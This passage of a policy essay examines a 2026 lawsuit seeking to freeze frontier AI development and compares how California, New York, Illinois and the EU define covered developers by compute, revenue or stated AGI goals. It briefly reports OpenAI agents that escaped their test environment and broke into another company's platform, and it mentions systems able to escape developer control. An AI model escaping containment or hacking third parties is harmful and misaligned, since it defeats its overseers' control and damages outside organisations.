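The plaintiffs may have left out the Chinese companies because a California court would struggle to enforce an order against them. That cannot explain why they left out SSI, which has an office in California and a more explicit goal than any defendant. One defendant is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, but that name only follows the president's relabelling of ordinary AI as super intelligence.

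According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs list developing AGI or superintelligence among five practices they consider unlawful. The other four are letting AI systems improve themselves, deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks, deploying systems that hack third parties, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

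If a court accepted that developing AGI was unlawful, a company's stated goal would help to show what its training runs were for. The plaintiffs could cite OpenAI's Charter, which promises to attempt to build AGI directly, as evidence against OpenAI, while Anthropic could point out that it has never used those words. The plaintiffs would still have to prove that a company was developing AGI and had not merely announced that aim. They also need a legal basis for calling the practice unlawful. California's Unfair Competition Law usually treats a business practice as unlawful because it breaks some other law, and no statute yet forbids building AGI. Bot Mutiny reports that the plaintiffs also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, which could provide that basis if a judge accepts the claim.

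EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that the order the nonprofits want would bar the defendants from developing or deploying anything more capable than their best systems on the day of filing. It would also bar them from using AI to conduct or direct research into more capable systems without human control. Because the order doesn't use the term AGI, a judge would not have to define human-level intelligence, but would have to decide when one model is more capable than another, which is difficult if the new model is better at programming and worse at medicine. The order would leave SSI and Microsoft free to overtake the defendants.

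The plaintiffs rely much more on executives' warnings than on their goals, using the warnings to argue that the companies know how dangerous their work is. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* (2026) summarises the allegation as knowingly creating technology that poses catastrophic risks. The complaint quotes Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that things go very badly, and Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". It also cites a Google DeepMind paper that described AGI by 2030 as plausible and warned that AGI could cause harm severe enough to destroy humanity permanently.

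Some of these quotations are better evidence than others of what the companies knew. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, and Musk compared AI to a demon in 2014, almost nine years before he introduced xAI. The most telling evidence is Anthropic's warning, in a document filed on 10 November 2026 for its planned sale of shares to the public, that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover. Companies list remote risks in such documents partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so the warning does not prove that Anthropic expects a catastrophe, but it makes it hard for the company to deny having considered the possibility.

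In addition to the warnings, the plaintiffs cite documented cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The complaint begins with the OpenAI agents that escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broke into another company's platform. It then describes incidents involving an Australian government health database and a false report to the police in Philadelphia. These incidents would support a case about inadequate control even if no executive had mentioned AGI or extinction.

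Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds the evidence of safety problems substantial but doubts that it justifies the order the plaintiffs seek. He argues that they treat an incomplete understanding of AI systems as if it meant that nobody could control them. Societies permit aircraft and medicines whose behavior nobody can predict with certainty, because people can test and monitor them. He also points out that proving a serious risk does not prove that a court has the power to suspend a whole line of technology. An executive's warning can help prove only the risk.

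The AI Safety Index gives companies credit when their leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks, but the lawsuit uses the same acknowledgements against them. A cautious lawyer would advise executives to talk like Mensch, who has said very little about such risks that his opponents can quote. If the lawsuit succeeds largely because of the quotations, outsiders may learn less in future about what developers fear, though the effect on candour should be smaller if it succeeds because of the hacking incidents.

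### Whether citing the goals repeats the companies' hype

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, is one of the best-known critics of how campaigners talk about AGI. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. Bender and three colleagues, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, wrote a reply that month accusing the letter's supporters of spreading hype about imaginary digital minds and distracting people from harm that companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the argument in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They think predictions of doom and promises of paradise both serve the companies, because both present the technology as immensely powerful.

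On this view, a campaigner who warns that OpenAI is building superintelligence is advertising for OpenAI. Altman's remark gives this some support, since in the sentence the lawsuit quotes about the end of the world, he goes on to predict that there will be great companies in the meantime.

The objection is out of date insofar as it rests on doubts about what AI systems can do. The AI Safety Index describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown security flaws across nearly every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks without human guidance. But companies can oversell even a powerful product, and Siegler's complaint that AGI had become a marketing term was about Astra, a very strong model. The objection therefore needs an answer that does not depend on how capable the models are.

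The claim "OpenAI says that it aims to build AGI" is true whether or not anyone can build AGI, but a campaigner who says "OpenAI will soon build AGI" adopts the company's forecast. The Statement on Superintelligence mostly reports a stated goal, while Aguirre makes both kinds of claim. The plaintiffs in California endorse the companies' predictions. After summarising the executives' warnings, they write, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong", and add that science and independent experts support those claims. Bender's objection is a strong one against that sentence, and the plaintiffs can answer it only with the independent evidence, because the executives' statements are not evidence that their own predictions are true.

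A company's stated goal of building AGI can also justify scrutiny even if the company never achieves it. An oil company needs a permit to drill before anyone knows whether it will find oil, because drilling itself can do damage. Similarly, developers trying to build AGI have already produced agents that broke into other organisations' computers, and people who doubt that AGI will be built can still think the developers should answer for those break-ins. If a company does not mean what it says about AGI, it should be examined for a different reason, which is that it may be raising money on a false promise.

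A rating can even discourage hype. A company that boasts of building superintelligence gets a bad grade if it has no plan to control it, which gives the company a reason to write a plan or stop boasting. But this works only if raters are more lenient with companies that make no such claim, and Mistral's F suggests that they may not be.

This reply supports modest demands, such as publishing a plan, answering a regulator's questions or allowing an inspection, but not a prison sentence or an order to stop development. Those measures need evidence that the danger is real and that milder rules would fail, and a company's ambition doesn't show either. Sanders and the plaintiffs in California therefore have to rely mainly on what AI systems have done and can do.

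Bender's worry about distraction is harder to settle, because time spent on superintelligence may well be time not spent on labour conditions. The Index does include current harms, with nine indicators for them and four for existential safety. It gave xAI a failing grade on current harms, partly because people had used xAI's Grok model to make sexual images of minors. Bender and her colleagues also used the companies' claims to decide which companies to examine, though they did not believe those claims. Their 2023 reply urged people to look at the exploitative practices of the companies that claimed to be building powerful digital minds.

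## Laws that pick out developers by computing power and revenue instead

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on advanced AI that identify developers by the training compute behind their models. The three state laws also take revenue into account. None of the four uses a company's goal of building AGI as a criterion, although campaigners often cite such goals.

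### The thresholds

California was the first state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed its law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

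Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when releasing it, report critical safety incidents (normally within 15 days), and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the large ones must also publish and follow a framework for managing that risk, and regularly send the state summaries of their risk assessments covering internal use of their models.

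According to JD Supra, New York's RAISE Act originally defined a large developer as one that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power to train such models. It also covered some smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that legislators then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The amended definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's figures and no longer mention imitation models. The Senate gives the effective date as 1 January 2027.

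Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and also takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An earlier version of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains the same two thresholds and requires large frontier developers to commission yearly independent audits from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the enacted law closely follows the other states' definitions and thresholds.

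The EU's AI Act applies to models rather than companies, and its threshold is ten times lower. A general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" under the Act if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The current text, in AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

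| Law | Training compute | Revenue | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million for the fuller duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million for the fuller duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million for the fuller duties | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
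| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | None | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |

Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

Under the stated-goal criterion, it is hard to say whether DeepMind's goal belongs to Alphabet. Laws that count affiliates' revenue avoid this problem because a corporate group's revenue is easy to add up. A research unit with no sales of its own still counts as large if its parent has enough revenue.

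### The reasons legislators gave

In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that they wanted to alert the public to serious risks from the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state might then need another law. They did not explain why they set the thresholds at 10²⁶ operations and $500 million.

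New York's amendment brought its law closer to California's, which is a reason to use the same figures but doesn't explain why they were chosen in the first place. In Illinois, Pritzker defended having a state law at all, saying that Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation but had been unwilling to, according to the Daily Herald.

The European Commission explained its use of training compute more fully in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It thought listing every capability that makes a model general-purpose would be impractical. Training compute combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number, which providers can estimate fairly easily. The Commission called it an "imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present.

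Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count. The Commission therefore considers what a model can do as well as the computing power used to train it, but not what its developer hopes to build next.

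*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research service, adds that developers can know how much compute a model used before they release it, and that outsiders can in principle check the figure. Models trained with more compute also generally cost more, so the rules apply mainly to developers with plenty of money.

From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The literal reading of the stated-goal criterion would do very well on all three. But the department must also make sure that the definitions pick out developers at the frontier, and a company's statement on its website that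 it aims to build AGI is poor evidence that it is at the frontier.

### The case for regulating the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should mainly target large developers, not particular models or uses. They think AI is more like banking than medicine, because AI products change quickly and their safety depends on the developer's practices. Regulators can approve medicines one at a time because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous through something its maker does after shipping it, whereas a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

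Rules about individual models can miss some of these risks. A developer might fail to protect an algorithm that would let a foreign rival build powerful models of its own, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems. It might also run hundreds of small models, each trained with little compute, that together are as dangerous as one large model. Regulating the company also avoids arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one, because the company could report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities in its systems.

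Their sample trigger would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending counts only if the research has the "express or foreseeable aim" of enabling a model to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with adaptability or reasoning at least comparable to typical human cognition. This is close to the usual definition of AGI, so the spending test also includes a goal test, on the equivalent-aim reading.

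The aim clause probably matters most for the companies it excludes. A carmaker that spent $2 billion on self-driving software would pass the spending test, but its research would not be aimed at general intelligence. The words "or foreseeable" make the clause harder to evade. If a developer spent billions on ever more general models but denied wanting human-level AI, a regulator could reply that the work was obviously heading there. A developer can foresee a result without aiming at it, so a court would still have to decide how much an outsider may infer.

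Ball and Ramakrishnan offer this wording only as an illustration. They also suggest counting only spending on computing power, or using a model's training compute to decide which companies a law covers and then regulating those companies as a whole. They call this last mixture a sensible intermediate step. SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months later, is close to it. The law applies to developers that train a large model, but a developer's framework must cover matters such as internal governance and the security of unreleased models.

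A company might try to stay below the $1 billion threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. The authors answer that banking and labour law already have ways of treating connected companies as one, and that an attempt by one of the few frontier companies would be obvious. If dangerous capabilities become cheap enough for many smaller developers to build, they think a law for the largest companies would still be necessary, but admit that they have no very good answer for the smaller ones.

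### How a company could escape each test

If an AGI company had to pay for audits, a risk officer and a public safety plan, removing "AGI" from its mission statement would be far cheaper than complying. Under the literal reading, it could avoid the rules even if it announced a more ambitious goal, as Meta did when it switched to "superintelligence" for unrelated reasons. Under the equivalent-aim reading, it would need a vaguer goal, such as Cohere's "scale intelligence", but adopting one would also require little sacrifice.

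Companies try to avoid most laws, but avoiding one based on a company's stated goal would be unusually harmful, because the company could reword the goal and change only what the public knows. A company that trains a smaller model to stay below a compute threshold at least changes what it builds, and the model may be less dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan see a similar danger in laws triggered by the discovery of dangerous capabilities, since a developer would have a reason not to look for them.

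Zhipu used its faith in AGI to appeal to investors, and a company that depends on that appeal might accept some legal duties rather than reword its goal. Legislators could also count statements made before the law passed, so that OpenAI could not leave the category by rewriting its Charter. This would not work for a company founded later, which could word its mission statement to avoid the law from the start.

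Developers can't avoid a compute test as easily as a stated-goal test by rewording their goals, but a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. As computing power gets cheaper and budgets grow, more developers cross the threshold, including some well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. But more efficient training methods also let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, so a dangerous model may fall below the threshold unless it is lowered.

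The EU already has the first problem. The drafters of the safety chapter of its code of practice assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. But Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. In 2025, Erben and colleagues had recommended raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The July 2026 amended text still set it at 10²⁵, although the Act requires the Commission to change it when necessary. The Center for Data Innovation notes that SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment, and wants Congress to have a federal body develop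 a definition based on capabilities.

Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the second problem with two models that OpenAI released in September 2024. The larger, o1, performed better when it had more computing power to work through a question, which a limit on training compute does not cover. The smaller, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) likewise describes the assumption that scale drives capability as one from the preceding years, when it had let regulators track companies through their use of chips and energy. Training scale has remained important, however, and GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's largest training run. The state laws also count compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which partly answers the objection.

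Developers also have some room to choose what computing power they count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a total should include failed training runs, or the computing power used to generate one model's training data with another model. Erben and colleagues found no standard method for calculating the total, and proposed that developers report two estimates, one based on their hardware and one on the size of the model and its data. A large gap between the two would be a reason to investigate.

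Revenue is easier to measure because companies already keep accounts, but it has little to do with danger. A company can raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model before it sells anything. If Safe Superintelligence (SSI) trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it would be a frontier developer in California but not a large one, because it has no revenue. It would have to report critical safety incidents, but not publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York has adopted California's test, but its original test would have covered SSI once it had trained such a model and spent $100 million on computing power.

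The EU AI Act has no revenue test, but its duties apply to providers that place a model on the EU market, which can include giving it away. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they are placed on the market. But Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases publicly may still fall under the Act. SSI therefore cannot assume that it would avoid the Act's duties by keeping a model to itself.

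Compute tests also give much less warning than stated goals. Under the EU guidelines, developers should estimate a model's compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks if it will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think developers usually know this one to three weeks before the run begins. SSI, by contrast, declared its goal when it was founded.

### Laws that already rely on declared purpose

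Legislators have used purpose as a criterion elsewhere, even though developers can reword their stated purposes. Under the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which are separate from its rules for general-purpose models, a system's classification often depends on its "intended purpose", meaning the use that the provider intends for it. For example, software that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, but similar software for ranking recipes is not.

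The Act defines a provider's intention by its instructions, sales and promotional materials, other statements and technical documentation. A provider that called its product a recipe sorter in the manual but advertised it to recruiters would struggle to deny that it was meant for recruitment. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, so their obligations do not depend only on how they describe their products.

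In the United States, a product can legally become a drug or a medical device because of its "intended use". Peppermint tea is normally a food, but it becomes a drug if it is sold as a cure for bowel disease. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules define intended use by the seller's objective intent, which the agency can judge from labels, advertisements, remarks by sales staff, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. Since 2021, the rules have stated that a company is not treated as intending an unapproved use of its approved product solely because it knows that doctors use it that way.

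The FDA took this approach furthest in 1996, when it claimed authority over cigarettes as devices for delivering nicotine, although the manufacturers denied selling a drug. The agency relied partly on internal company documents about nicotine's effects. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2000 because Congress had not given the FDA authority over tobacco. The Court did not decide whether such evidence could prove an intended use when the seller made no medical claims.

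A regulator could look for an aim to build AGI in similar places, such as investor presentations, recruitment material, research plans and contracts. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, for example, made commercial rights depend on AGI. That would have been good evidence of OpenAI's aim even without the Charter. A company would therefore gain little by deleting "AGI" from its website if it kept using the term with investors.

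This would solve only part of the problem, because an AI company that stops talking about AGI can still sell the same model to the same customers, whereas a company that stops advertising its tea as a cure loses the customers who wanted a cure. The AI company's investors and recruits might care, but it could reassure them in private. The regulator would therefore need the power to demand internal documents before it knew whether the law covered the company.

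A product's design is also weaker evidence of its developer's goal in AI than in medicine. An active ingredient may point to a particular disease, but a large general-purpose model looks much the same whether its developer wants AGI or a better office assistant. If a regulator treated training such a model as proof that a developer aims to build AGI, Mistral would count as an AGI company despite its chief executive's denials. The regulator would then be testing developers' conduct rather than their stated goals.

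The three state laws already contain a small test of this kind, because they define a foundation model partly as one "designed for generality of output". A developer that called its chatbot a narrow product would probably not avoid the definition, since a court could examine how the company had built it. The test works because it concerns the purpose of an existing model, which leaves evidence in the model's training data and abilities. An ambition for a future model may leave little evidence beyond what people at the company have said or written.

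### Seven companies under three tests

The table shows how the tests apply to six real companies and to Alder, the invented eight-person start-up that promises AGI on its website. The "stated goal" column uses the equivalent-aim reading, and "unknown" means that the evidence discussed here is not enough to answer the question.

| Company | Stated goal | More than 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | More than 10²⁶ operations (states) | Revenue above $500 million |
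|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, if one combines several statements | Almost certainly | Very likely | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Yes |
| Mistral | No | Unknown | Unlikely for Mistral Large 3; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| DeepSeek | Yes | Not for V3; otherwise unknown | Not for V3; otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| Safe Superintelligence | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | No |
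| Alder (invented) | Yes | No | No | No |

Some of the compute entries are rough estimates. The OpenAI entry is based on the more than 100,000 processors that trained Astra. If each could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and spent 40% of that capacity on useful work, together they would pass 10²⁶ operations in about a month. For the other models, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

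OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta meet nearly every criterion, so the choice of criterion makes little difference to them. Using computing power or revenue mainly spares Anthropic an argument about whether "powerful AI" in its statements means AGI.

Mistral has declared no AGI goal but may well have to follow the EU's systemic-risk rules. Mistral Large 3 uses about 41 billion parameters per token, so it would cross the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP if Mistral trained it on more than about 41 trillion tokens. It is unlikely to have reached the states' threshold, which would take ten times as many tokens. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) named Mistral among the companies whose models would come under the EU's new rules, but did not distinguish systemic-risk models from other foundation models.

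DeepSeek's founder named AGI as the company's goal, but training its V3 model took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU threshold and about a thirtieth of the states'. That estimate is based on DeepSeek's own figures of 37 billion parameters used for each token and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The Commission could have designated a model like R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but SB 53 gives California's officials no such power over a model below the threshold.

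Alder meets only the goal test, and California's legislators intended to spare small companies like it. They seem less likely to have meant to exempt SSI from the law's fuller duties, since it lacks only revenue and perhaps a large enough model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would handle both companies better. It would exclude Alder, which spends far less than $1 billion, and it would cover SSI, which has the money and the declared aim, as soon as SSI planned to spend more than $1 billion on research in a single year.
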